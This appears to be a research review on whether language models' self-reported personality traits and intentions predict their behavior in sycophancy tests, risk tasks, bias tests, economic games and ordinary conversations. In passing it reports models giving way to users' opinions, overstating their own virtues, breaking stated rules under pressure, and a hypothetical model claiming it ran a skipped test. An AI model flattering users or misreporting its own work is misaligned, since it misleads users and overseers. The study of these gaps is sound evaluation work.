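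The sycophancy score includes ordinary inconsistency. Suppose the user's opinion has no influence and the model answers yes to a dilemma 70% of the time. Two independent answers would then differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and the task would count every difference as sycophancy. Asking the second time without the user's opinion would show how often answers change anyway, but the two-step task does not do this. The score is also harder to interpret because many moral dilemmas have no agreed answer. Changing an answer to a close dilemma after hearing an argument is not necessarily a mistake, unlike abandoning a correct fact.

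Calibration is honesty only in a narrow sense. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy can still lie about what it did, for example by telling a user that it ran a test it had skipped, while an overconfident model may be reporting its best estimate in good faith. Han and colleagues base the expected directions partly on human research into intellectual humility, which is closer to knowing one's limits than to refusing to deceive. The consistency score is also easy to misread. Han and colleagues plot it so that higher means more consistent but describe the regressions with higher meaning less consistent, so readers need to check which version a sign refers to.

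The word-association task differs greatly from the human test it is based on, which uses response times to detect associations that people may not want to admit. The subject of the question is obvious when a model has to write "Black" or "White" next to "hostile", and training may have taught the model to spread the words evenly. The score could then reflect how well developers prepared the model for such questions.

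Some of the expected human directions are better supported than others. In many studies, people high in conscientiousness do take fewer risks. Self-regulation is expected to increase sycophancy because flattery takes effort, so people with depleted self-control flatter less skillfully. That is quite different from a language model changing a yes to a no. Extraversion is expected to make confidence ratings more consistent because talking with others may encourage reflection. The sign count gives these guesses the same weight as the better-supported directions. If a quarter of the expected signs were wrong, even models that behaved exactly like people would match only 75% of them. Han and colleagues took the directions from published studies and did not test people on the same tasks, so there is no human score to compare with Qwen3-235B's 82%.

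### Later models and reasoning models

Later repetitions have not given better evidence that Big Five scores predict behavior. In a follow-up from June 2026, the same group (Kocielnik and colleagues) tested eleven models, some of them newer, and found only 3 significant correlations out of 88, about as many as chance would produce and far fewer than in the first experiment. Only 1 of the 3 had the expected direction.

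None of the Big Five traits predicted sycophancy in two small reasoning models, even though the models could think about their answers in both the questionnaire and the sycophancy task. The blogger haliseker repeated both tests on these models in *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?* Both models learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, but one started from a Qwen model and the other from a Llama model. Each answered the 44 questionnaire items and 52 moral dilemmas under 27 settings. Agreeableness and sycophancy correlated at −.02 in both models.

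If each of those correlations rests on 27 settings, they are compatible with true values from about −.40 to +.36, so they add only weak evidence against a link as strong as the one in humans. Also contrary to expectation, the Llama-based model described itself as more agreeable on average than the other model (3.55 against 3.31) but changed fewer answers (11.9% against 31.2%). With only two models, a difference in that direction would occur by chance half the time.

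The more useful finding is that the model changed its answer every time on some dilemmas and never on others. Knowing only the dilemma was enough to tell a changed answer from an unchanged one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. On the dilemmas with many changes, the model had already been inconsistent before the user expressed a view. On those with few changes, it had given the same first answer 99.5% of the time. We would expect this pattern if the score partly measures uncertainty about particular questions, and it leaves less for a general trait to explain.

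When the models did change an answer, they openly deferred to the user in only 15% of cases. In 73%, they built a new ethical argument for the opposite conclusion, for instance by switching from saving the most lives to respecting each person's rights. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested a wider range of models and tasks. They found that reasoning generally reduced sycophancy in the final answer but sometimes disguised it behind one-sided arguments or faulty calculations. They also found more sycophancy on subjective tasks, so a score based entirely on moral dilemmas may overstate how often a model would give way on a factual question.

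Newer models also describe themselves in ways that seem to conflict with their known failures. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as obedient and rebellious. The researchers contrast the models' claims of precision with hallucination, their claims of kindness with sycophancy, and their claims of obedience with failures in agentic work. This suggests that the self-descriptions are too favorable, but they could still rank the models correctly.

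The best evidence that a questionnaire can predict behavior across models comes from a study that did not use the Big Five. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, most of them with a medium amount of reasoning. Each model answered two surveys about risk, with 30 and 53 questions, and chose between lotteries and sure payments, such as a 50% chance of $20 or a guaranteed $8.

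The behavior they wanted to predict was advice. They collected 508 dilemmas from 254 people, such as whether to pay for training in a completely new career, and another 26 from real chatbot conversations. Each model wrote responses, and a separate model judged which of two responses recommended more risk. From these comparisons the researchers gave every model a riskiness score *s*, using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that A's response is riskier than B's is

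e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

Models that reported more willingness to take risks in the surveys also gave riskier advice, but their lottery choices did not predict their advice. Similarly, Fish and colleagues found that people's survey answers predicted which AI-written advice they preferred, but their lottery choices did not. Survey answers were a stronger predictor for models than for people.

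The results may differ from the earlier experiment's because Fish and colleagues compared different models rather than settings of one model, and because they measured advice on everyday problems. The Columbia Card Task states its odds and payoffs, which makes it closer to the lotteries, so its mismatch with a questionnaire may be due as much to the task as to the self-report. But Fish and colleagues' surveys also asked about risk directly. A developer who wants to know how boldly a model will advise users has some reason to ask it about risk, and much less reason to rely on its extraversion score.

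## Do personality scores predict cooperation and bargaining?

Models' answers to surveys about risk predicted their advice, but there is no equally good evidence that their personality scores predict cooperation. Most experiments on cooperation assign a model a personality in the prompt and record how it plays. The assigned personality often changes its play a great deal. Few experiments have tested whether the scores a model reports without an assigned personality predict its choices, and their results are inconclusive.

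### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs that Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) used in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, with the first player's points first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
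| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), but two defectors get only 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3. When the game is repeated, defecting can earn less overall because the other player can respond. For example, a tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Against this player, cooperating for ten rounds earns 30 points, defecting for ten rounds earns 14, and cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 32.

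In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. According to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), researchers consider it a pure measure of prosociality because the recipient cannot retaliate. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing, so a fair offer may come from generosity or from fear of rejection.

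### Models' own scores

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) comes closest to a direct test across many models. Each of 24 models rated 15 statements about its own altruism, then made 17 choices between a selfish and a generous option, such as splitting $10 anonymously as $10 and $0 or as $5 each. Self-reports and choices correlated at .36, with a 95% confidence interval from −.04 to .66. That interval includes both no correlation and correlations stronger than psychologists usually find in people.

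A single model can make a large difference in a sample this small. Llama-3.1-8B rated its altruism about three standard deviations below the average, though its choices were fairly typical. Based on the reported averages, excluding it would raise the correlation to about .42, right at the usual threshold for significance. Andric also measured how strongly the models associated words such as "generous" with other people's interests. This measure correlated with the choices at −.63 in a pilot with eight models, but at +.22 across all 24 models.

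Andric puts more weight on the finding that the models overstate their altruism. They rated it 5.65 out of 7 on average, which converts to 77.5%, and chose the generous option 65.6% of the time. But a rating of 5.65 doesn't imply that a model will choose generously 77.5% of the time. The prompts also asked the models to advise a friend, so the choices partly measure what they advise others to do.

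Sakai and colleagues made a smaller comparison using the Big Five. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a 44-item questionnaire 20 times each, and the average agreeableness scores were 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27. Each model then played 100 ten-round games against each of five fixed strategies, with prompts that didn't mention personality. GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated fairly often even with opponents that always defected or chose at random. GPT-5 rarely cooperated with random opponents, and it often defected in the last round against cooperative ones.

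Agreeableness can't account for these differences, because it was nearly the same in all three models. Conscientiousness did vary (4.06, 4.12 and 4.69), but three models are too few to test whether it predicts cooperation. Even an unrelated trait has a one-in-three chance of ranking three models in the same order as their cooperation or in the reverse order. The models also had instructions to earn as many points as possible, so defecting in the last round may reflect competent play rather than low agreeableness.

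Cooperation varies much more in a larger set of models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's successive small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. If models' agreeableness scores generally cluster as tightly as they did in Sakai and colleagues' experiment, the scores are unlikely to predict differences this large.

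Affonso did not use personality questionnaires, but the game results suggest that no single trait would predict all of this behavior. Trust followed a pattern similar to cooperation, but Affonso reports that cooperative models did not demand smaller shares in bargaining. Cooperation and bargaining may still be partly related, since Anthropic's models both cooperated more and demanded less than OpenAI's newest ones.

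Models also differ in when they cooperate, which overall cooperation rates don't show. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about 56% of the time overall but never in the final round, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Both could agree equally strongly with a questionnaire item about liking to cooperate.

### Supplying the trait in the prompt

In their second experiment, Sakai and colleagues gave each model its own measured personality scores and repeated the games. All three models cooperated more. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperated more with opponents that always defected or chose at random, and earned fewer points as a result. GPT-5 cooperated almost 100% of the time with opponents that cooperated or reciprocated, but still cooperated less with the others.

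If the scores had already described how the models played, repeating them in the prompt should have made little difference. The prompt's wording is a likelier explanation for the difference, because it in effect instructed the model to cooperate. According to the paper's appendix, *Prompts used in the experiments*, an agreeableness score of 4.27 came with the sentence "You are generally cooperative and trusting, prioritizing harmony and others' well-being." The prompt also told the model to consider its personality when making decisions.

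The third experiment set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the others at their measured values. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. This effect is much larger than that of persona prompts on sycophancy. Defecting throughout against tit-for-tat earns less than half as many points as cooperating, so the models apparently put the assigned personality ahead of the instruction to earn points.

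Sakai and colleagues conclude that agreeableness matters most, but the trait descriptions in the prompts partly build in that result. At an agreeableness score of 1, the prompt describes the model as "highly competitive and skeptical", which is nearly an instruction on how to play. Low openness is described only as a preference for familiar approaches and conventional thinking, which doesn't indicate whether to cooperate. Some other traits did have effects. For instance, GPT-4o cooperated more with constant defectors when its extraversion was 5, and less when its conscientiousness was 5.

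Sakai and colleagues argue that the models were not simply matching words in the prompt, because they adjusted to their opponents. But a model told both to be cooperative and to earn points would also adjust, because cooperating raises its score against some opponents and not others. When the description was competitive enough, GPT-4o and GPT-5 stopped adjusting.

A steering vector can change a model's trait without describing it in the game prompt. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (Ong et al., 2025) used this method on one model, Mistral-Nemo, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Sakai and colleagues' summary, increasing agreeableness and conscientiousness made the model cooperate more but also made it easier to exploit. This suggests that the effect does not depend entirely on a written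 instruction during play, although the vectors came from contrasting prompts.

### Offers and responses in the ultimatum game

In a much larger experiment, assigning a personality worked for only one of the two roles. *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 open models one of five levels of the Dark Factor, a tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. The lowest level described someone who puts fairness before personal gain, and the highest described someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests.

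As proposer, the model could split €40 equally or keep €32 and offer €8. As responder, it could accept the €8 offer or reject it, leaving both players with nothing. Ferraz and colleagues compared over 400,000 of these decisions with those of 4,166 people. The people's Dark Factor scores came from questionnaires, so the comparison is between traits assigned to the models and traits measured in people.

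The proposers followed their assigned profiles. Their fair offers fell from 91% at the lowest level to 17% at the highest, a steeper drop than among people, whose fair offers fell from 90% to 34%. The responders accepted 80% of offers on average, close to the human 81%, but their acceptance rate rose from 69% at the lowest level to 92% at the middle one, then fell to 75% at the highest. Among people, it fell by 76 percentage points from the lowest level to the highest. In places the text describes high-scoring people as more willing to accept unfair offers, but in the data they were less willing.

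The 80% average also combines very different models. Five accepted every offer at every level, while one accepted only about 20% overall. In the journal version, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) estimate that the assigned level explained 37% of the variation in offers but only 4% of the variation in responses. Differences between models explained 23% of the variation in offers and 42% of the variation in responses.

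The responders' stated reasons changed much more than their decisions. Between the lowest and highest levels, the share of justifications containing the word "fairness" fell from 89% to 9%, while the share containing "gain" rose from 30% to 73%. Ferraz and colleagues found shifts like these in both roles. A developer who read only the justifications would greatly overestimate how much the prompt had changed the responders' behavior.

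Ferraz and colleagues suggest that personality matters less when the payoffs are clear. A responder who cares only about money should take €8 over nothing. A proposer has to weigh fairness against profit and guess what the other player will accept, so personality can affect the decision more. The same reasoning could apply to the Columbia Card Task, where a model can work out the best number of cards to turn over.

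But clear payoffs can't fully explain the result, because people faced the same choice between €8 and nothing, and their responses varied strongly with their scores. The prompts may also have been unclear about what a ruthless responder would do. Such a person might take the money or reject the offer out of spite, whereas a ruthless proposer would plainly keep €32.

A follow-up with five of the models supports this second explanation. The new descriptions spelled out what each personality implied for the game, such as that a selfish responder sees €8 as better than nothing and a fair-minded one wants to punish greed. The average correlation between the assigned trait level and acceptance went from −.29 to +.46. The responders now followed their profiles, but their correlation was further from the −.31 found in people. The result depended on the instructions about how to play as well as on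 the trait.

In a small test of two newer models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 made only fair offers at the two lowest levels and no fair offers at the three highest. People's fair offers decreased more gradually as the level rose. GPT-5.1 also accepted every offer, whatever its assigned personality.

### When assigned traits reproduce human results

Other experiments have reproduced human patterns more successfully. Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, wrote two prompts for each trait, one describing a person high in it and the other a person low in it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The method combines the probabilities under the two prompts:

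P′ = softmax[P_high + λ(P_high − P_low)]

Softmax turns the resulting numbers back into probabilities. A higher λ exaggerates whatever the high-trait prompt makes more likely, and a strongly negative λ pushes the model toward the low-trait description. This lets researchers vary a trait by degrees without writing a new prompt for each level.

Yeh and colleagues varied λ from −30 to 30 in a dictator game where the model had $100 to share with a coworker. The amount the model gave away correlated with λ at .74 for honesty-humility, .49 for agreeableness and −.03 for emotionality. The three traits fall in the same order in studies of people. That match would occur by chance one time in six, so it is only modest evidence, but the result for emotionality shows that not every personality description changes giving.

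The researchers chose how far to vary λ, so these correlations are not comparable to those between human traits and behavior. They also correlated giving with a setting they controlled, not with the model's questionnaire answers. The description of high honesty-humility was of a character who never takes advantage of others and has no interest in a lavish lifestyle, which is close to an instruction on how to divide the money.

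An assigned personality may have little effect when a model already has a strong tendency of its own. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) assigned 20 characters to four small open models in a repeated game with the same payoffs as Sakai and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. Both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Phi-4 and Ministral cooperated throughout most of their games, while the two Gemma models varied more. Trusting and principled characters cooperated most consistently, but each character played only eight games, so differences between character types are tentative.

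Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, studied both the social value orientation assigned to models and the models' own. This orientation is the weight someone gives to other people's gains relative to their own, and researchers measure it with a series of choices about dividing resources. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking 75% of a growing pot. The first player can take 30 units and leave 10 for the other. If the first player passes, the second can take 60 and leave 20.

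The researchers gave eight models orientations that had been measured in human players. At nearly every step, a more prosocial orientation made the models less likely to end the game, and more prosocial people were also less likely to end it. The gap between the models' choices and people's shrank by an average of 25% in one version of the game and 36% in another. In the first version, though, six of the eight models still matched human play less closely than coin flips would.

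When Saponara and colleagues measured the models' own orientations, the results depended on prompt type and presentation order. They conclude that a model can be useful for simulating people without stable social preferences of its own, as long as it can make choices that match a described preference. A model playing without a persona has no description to follow, so even a strong persona effect does not show that the model's own questionnaire scores predict how it will play.

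## Does asking about the specific behavior predict it better?

Questions about a specific behavior predict it better than Big Five questions do, but mostly while the model can still see its own answers. In the June 2026 experiment, Kocielnik and colleagues found almost no link between Big Five scores and behavior. When they asked about the task itself, the correlation averaged .40 on three of the four tasks. When they moved the task to a new conversation, the correlation fell to about zero for sycophancy and .12 for risk-taking, but was still .53 for honesty.

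The experiment compares questions about broad traits with questions about specific intentions, a shared conversation with separate ones, and ordinary changes in settings with persona prompts. It covers eleven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. The tasks are versions of Han and colleagues' tests of risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and bias.

### Asking about an intention

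The specific questions came from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to predict particular actions. In *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire*, Ajzen explains that intention depends on attitude (how good or bad the person considers the action), subjective norm (the social pressure they feel to do it) and perceived behavioral control (how capable they believe they are of doing it). Intention then leads to action if the person has enough real control. Hagger, Cheung, Ajzen and colleagues add that, under the theory, people are more likely to act on their intentions when their perceived control is high.

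Before writing any items, the researcher defines the behavior by its target, action, context and time. Ajzen's example is exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next three months. Every item then refers to exactly that behavior.

One of Kocielnik and colleagues' items for the Columbia Card Task begins "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" and then names the task and the next 20 rounds. The action is following the strategy, the target is the cards, the context is the task and the time is those 20 rounds. A typical Big Five item, "I see myself as someone who worries a lot", counts toward neuroticism and could apply to anything the model does. Using it to predict card choices requires the further assumption that worriers take fewer risks.

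In people, specific questions predict behavior about twice as well as broad traits. *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) reviewed 185 studies and found an average correlation of .47 between intention and behavior. *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices* reports .45 for what people eat, and McDermott (2016) cites an average of .53 across many behaviors. Armitage and Conner also found that intention and perceived control together accounted for 31% of the variance in behavior when people reported it themselves, but only 20% when researchers observed it or took it from records.

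These are correlations, and McDermott finds the evidence that changing an intention changes the behavior less convincing than the correlations themselves. A developer who changes a model's stated intentions likewise can't be sure that its behavior will change.

### Two policies for each task

Kocielnik and colleagues asked about two policies, or ways of doing the task, for each behavior.

| Task | One policy | The other policy |
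|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Loss-averse strategy | Gain-seeking strategy |
| Sycophancy | Independent judgment | Deferring to the user when uncertain |
| Honesty | Confidence that matches accuracy | Confidence that stays stable |
| Bias | Unbiased sorting | Fast, intuitive sorting |

In each run, the model rated about 13 statements about one policy from 1 to 7 and then did the task. The model received no instruction to act consistently with its answers. The researchers scored how well its behavior matched the policy in the questionnaire. For example, turning over many cards counted as a good match if the questionnaire was about a gain-seeking policy and a poor match if it was about a loss-averse one.

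Each within-model correlation compares self-reports with match scores over about 54 runs, one for each policy under each of 27 combinations of settings. The researchers then averaged the correlations across models.

### When the questionnaire stays in view

In a shared conversation, the correlation was .67 for honesty, .47 for sycophancy and .22 for the card task. On the same three tasks, the best Big Five traits reached only .06 or .07, and just 3 of the 88 Big Five correlations were significant.

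The overall figure of .40 averages six correlations, two for each task. One uses intention, and the other uses the part of the theory that the researchers had matched to the task in advance. The matched part predicted behavior well for honesty (attitude, .67), but not for the card task (perceived control, .14) or sycophancy (subjective norm, .19). These three alone average about .36. Kocielnik and colleagues also describe risk-taking in their appendix as mainly a matter of attitude, yet attitude correlated with card choices at only .02. The specific questions did better than the Big Five, but it was hard to know beforehand which ones would predict well.

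The specific questions also did better partly because of how Kocielnik and colleagues set up the comparison. These questions mention a policy, and the score measures whether the model follows it, while the Big Five questions give no hint about the task. The researchers chose this design to test the effect of being specific, but it means the questionnaire can influence the behavior as well as predict it.

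The Big Five scores also had little chance of predicting anything within a model, because their variation was mostly noise. When the researchers gave the questionnaire twice under the same settings, in different conversations, the two sets of scores correlated at between .01 and .10, depending on the trait, compared with .53 for intention. With a questionnaire reliability of .05 and a task reliability of .40, even a true correlation of .50 would shrink to about .07, so the experiment can't rule out a link.

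Comparing models with one another gives slightly different results. Models with higher average neuroticism turned over fewer cards, with a standardized slope of .63 in the expected direction (95% confidence interval .21 to 1.05). The corresponding slope for intention was only .24. Contrary to expectation, models with higher openness showed more bias. The neuroticism result is worth testing again, but with eleven models and several traits examined, it would be a poor basis for choosing a model.

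### One model's answers can mislead where another's work

The correlation averaged .40 but varied widely between models. Averaged over all four tasks, it was .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and .72 for Qwen3-235B, but −.11 for Phi-4 and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On honesty, the two Claude models were at opposite ends of the range, with .97 for Haiku and −.73 for Sonnet. Someone who had validated the questionnaire on Haiku would therefore have predicted Sonnet's behavior in the wrong direction.

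On the three tasks other than bias, 33 of the 64 available correlations were significant and positive, and 9 were significant and negative. Chance would produce one or two of each. So the links are real, but a developer has to check their direction separately for each model.

Specific questions can also fail because the answers are all nearly the same. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models stated their commitment to a rule before coming under pressure to break it. A judge model rated the commitment at 4 or 5 out of 5 in every run, but each model still broke the rule in between 2.9% and 6.2% of its runs. The stated commitment barely predicted which runs those would be.

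### When the task starts a new conversation

Kocielnik and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. They kept the model, temperature, seed and system prompt the same, but the task conversation no longer contained the questions or the model's answers. This is closer to normal use, where a developer might give a model a questionnaire before release and users would never see it.

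To find out what had changed, they also compared each measure across the two versions of the experiment. Self-report consistency is the correlation between a model's answers in the two versions under matched settings, and behavior consistency is the same correlation for its behavior.

| Task | Correlation, shared conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Self-report consistency | Behavior consistency |
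|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Card task | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

For sycophancy, the self-reports stayed fairly consistent while the behavior did not. In Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, behavior consistency was about −.9, so the settings with the most deference in one version tended to have the least in the other. For honesty, behavior also changed more than self-reports. The card task doesn't fit the researchers' account, because its self-reports were less consistent than the behavior.

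Only two of the eleven models kept a clearly positive average correlation. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from .75 to .65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from .38 to .66. Qwen3-235B had the largest drop, from .72 to −.14.

The separate conversations are also the fairer comparison with people, because Armitage and Conner counted only behavior measured after the questionnaire, when people no longer had their answers in front of them. Kocielnik and colleagues note that .40 is within the human range, but the models' correlations on honesty, sycophancy and the card task average about .21 in separate conversations. That is closer to the human figure for broad traits than to the .47 for intentions. The human studies also compare different people, while these correlations come from settings of one model.

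### A common cause or priming

Kocielnik and colleagues propose two reasons why self-reports and behavior might agree. The first is a common cause, in which training gives the model a lasting tendency that shapes both its answers and its actions. The second is priming, in which the questionnaire itself shifts the behavior. For example, a model that has just rated several statements about independent judgment may then judge independently because those statements are still in its context.

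Running the questionnaire and the behavioral test in separate conversations prevents the questionnaire from priming the behavior. Any correlation that remains must come from something the conversations share. That could be a tendency from training, but it could also be the temperature or the system prompt, so the correlation doesn't prove that the model has a stable disposition. If the correlation disappears, the model could still have a stable disposition, because a lasting tendency may hardly vary across settings.

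Priming can strongly affect the models' average behavior. With no questionnaire in the conversation, the models gave way to the user on 55% of dilemmas. They gave way on 43% after questions about deferring when uncertain, and almost never after questions about independent judgment. A developer who tested sycophancy right after asking about independence would conclude that the models were almost never sycophantic.

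The card task showed a similar effect, but mainly for questions about gain-seeking. The models turned over 18.9 cards on average after those questions, 8.1 after questions about loss aversion, and 8.9 with no questionnaire. The loss-aversion questions made little difference, apparently because loss-averse play was already the models' default.

Even including the Big Five questionnaire in the conversation changed behavior, although it mentions none of these policies. Deference fell from 55% to 17% of dilemmas, and the average number of cards rose from 8.9 to 13.2. So a questionnaire can change behavior without predicting it. Text in a conversation can also change self-reports. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad found that examples from the wrong source shifted the reports of three open models toward the answers in those examples.

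To estimate which explanation matters more for each task, Kocielnik and colleagues compared how far self-reports and behavior moved between the two policies:

R = |d| for self-reports / |d| for behavior

Here *d* is the difference between the policies in standard deviations. For sycophancy, behavior moved by 7.50 standard deviations and self-reports by .92, so *R* is .12. *R* is .56 for the card task, 2.05 for honesty and 4.07 for bias. A low *R* suggests priming, because the questionnaire changed what the model did more than what it said. Ranking the four tasks by *R* gives the same order as ranking them by the absolute size of the correlation in separate conversations. With only four tasks, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24.

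The steering experiment by Kocielnik, Song and colleagues also counts against a common cause for self-reported risk-taking and risky choices. In four open models, the vectors that changed risky choices were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-reports about risk. If one internal tendency drove both, we would expect the two sets of vectors to overlap more.

### Why honesty survived

Honesty is the best candidate for a common cause, but most of the result comes from three models. In separate conversations, the correlation was .97 for Llama 3.3 70B, .95 for Qwen3-235B and .86 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In seven of the other eight models it was .15 or less. Kocielnik and colleagues partly attribute the surviving link to differences between models because, they say, models that endorse calibrated confidence more also update their confidence more reliably. Such differences can't explain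 the .53 correlation, because it was calculated within each model.

The scoring could also produce a correlation without any prediction. Suppose a model rates calibrated confidence at 6.5 and stable confidence at 4, and its ordinary answers happen to score .9 for calibration and .6 for stability. Over the 54 observations, the higher ratings go with the higher match scores, so the correlation is positive in any conversation, even if a stronger endorsement never goes with a better match within either policy. The researchers' plots show two clusters of points, one for each policy, on honesty, sycophancy and bias. Only the card task shows a gradual relationship within each policy.

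In a stricter analysis, Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted a model's rating of one policy from its rating of the other for each setting, did the same for its behavior after each questionnaire, and correlated the two differences. In shared conversations, the correlation rose from .22 to .46 for the card task but fell from .47 to −.02 for sycophancy. The method doesn't work for honesty because a model's confidence can be both calibrated and stable, so the researchers call the honesty result provisional.

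### The negative correlation on the bias test

Kocielnik and colleagues count the bias test's correlation of −.59 as support for the theory, but this is disputable. They included the test because automatic associations are supposed to be outside voluntary control, so intentions should not predict them and the correlation should be near zero. In the figures they cite, people's stated attitudes correlate weakly and positively with their scores on such tests, at about .15 to .25.

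The researchers attribute the negative result to compensatory effort, in which people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes end up showing more of it. They suggest that safety training taught the models to endorse fairness without removing the underlying associations.

A simpler explanation lies in the match scores. Suppose a model strongly endorses unbiased sorting, rates fast, intuitive sorting lower, and then makes the same stereotyped choices both times. Its behavior matches the policy it prefers poorly and the other policy well, so the correlation is strongly negative even though no effort by the model backfired. The high behavior consistency of .98 fits this explanation. In the analysis of differences, which uses the raw bias scores, the correlation was weakly positive (.16) rather than strongly negative.

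This has little effect on the overall comparison with the Big Five. Kocielnik and colleagues report that 41 of 77 correlations were significant and agreed with the theory, and only 8 of those 41 come from the bias test. It affects the averages for individual models more, because the same negative correlations lower them. Without the bias test, Claude Haiku 4.5's average in a shared conversation would rise from .75 to about .90, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from −.53 to about −.37.

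### Characters steadied the answers but not the link

Small changes in temperature and system prompt may be too weak to give a model a stable identity across conversations. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 persona prompts instead, including a former Olympic discus thrower, a hobbyist potter and a retired Saudi businessman.

The characters made self-reports steadier. Across separate conversations, the correlation between repeated intention scores rose from .53 to .67, and between repeated openness scores from .01 to .61. But the characters did not restore the link between self-report and behavior. Across separate conversations, that correlation went from −.07 to .09 for sycophancy, from .12 to .10 for the card task, and from .53 to .38 for honesty. None of the nine models that had lost the link regained it, and the link weakened in the two that had kept it, from .65 to .40 in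 Claude Haiku 4.5 and from .66 to .50 in Llama 3.3 70B.

This rules out unstable self-reports as the main problem, at least for these characters. Other personas might still connect self-reports with behavior. Being a potter implies nothing about how many cards to turn over, whereas the trait descriptions in Sakai and colleagues' cooperation experiment gave the model much more information about how to play. The characters also increased the standard deviation of intention scores only slightly, from .51 to .63, and the increase was not statistically reliable.

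### One behavior at a time

Kocielnik and colleagues analyzed each task separately and did not report whether the settings that made a model more sycophantic also made it less honest, or whether its intentions in one task correlated with its intentions in another. So even if a model's attitude toward calibrated confidence predicts its confidence ratings, that alone doesn't show whether training the model to be better calibrated will change how often it gives in to users.

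Specific questions are also less useful for finding unexpected side effects, because the developer has to choose the behavior in advance. Broad traits were attractive because one questionnaire might help developers anticipate changes in many behaviors. Once a developer knows which behavior to check, testing it directly may cost little more than asking about it. Kocielnik and colleagues' main experiment, including all the behavioral tasks, took about 103,000 requests to the models and cost roughly $200.

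## Do self-reports match what models do in open-ended conversations?

The Big Five may be the wrong traits to ask a language model about. Psychologists derived them from differences between people, and an item about being shy or moody may not describe any difference between chatbots. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) ask in *Personality Without Persons?* whether these questionnaires suit language models. Models' answers don't reproduce the five factors found in people's answers, which is one reason to doubt it. If the traits don't fit, a weak link between Big Five scores and behavior is little evidence about self-reports in general. Models might still answer accurately when asked about their own habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers.

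In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Contreras found that self-reports mostly don't match what models do in open-ended conversations. The models' descriptions of their habits had an average correlation of only .09 with people's ratings of their responses.

### A questionnaire about chatbots' habits

Contreras's 300 items cover ways language models are known to differ, such as flattery, hedging, refusals and unrequested detail. For 240 of them, the model reports how much it agrees with a statement, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

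The five factors came from the agreement items, 100 of which measure them:

- Responsiveness: adapting to users and engaging with them.
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- Guardedness: caution, and refusing ambiguous requests.
- Boldness: originality, confidence and strong opinions.
- Verbosity: disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user messages, four for each factor. One asks for restaurant recommendations, which a model can answer with firm opinions or with a neutral list. Each model answered each message five times, which gave 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these on all five factors, with a median of 37 ratings per model. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, served as AI judges. Together they scored all 2,500 responses, and none rated models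 from its own company.

The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

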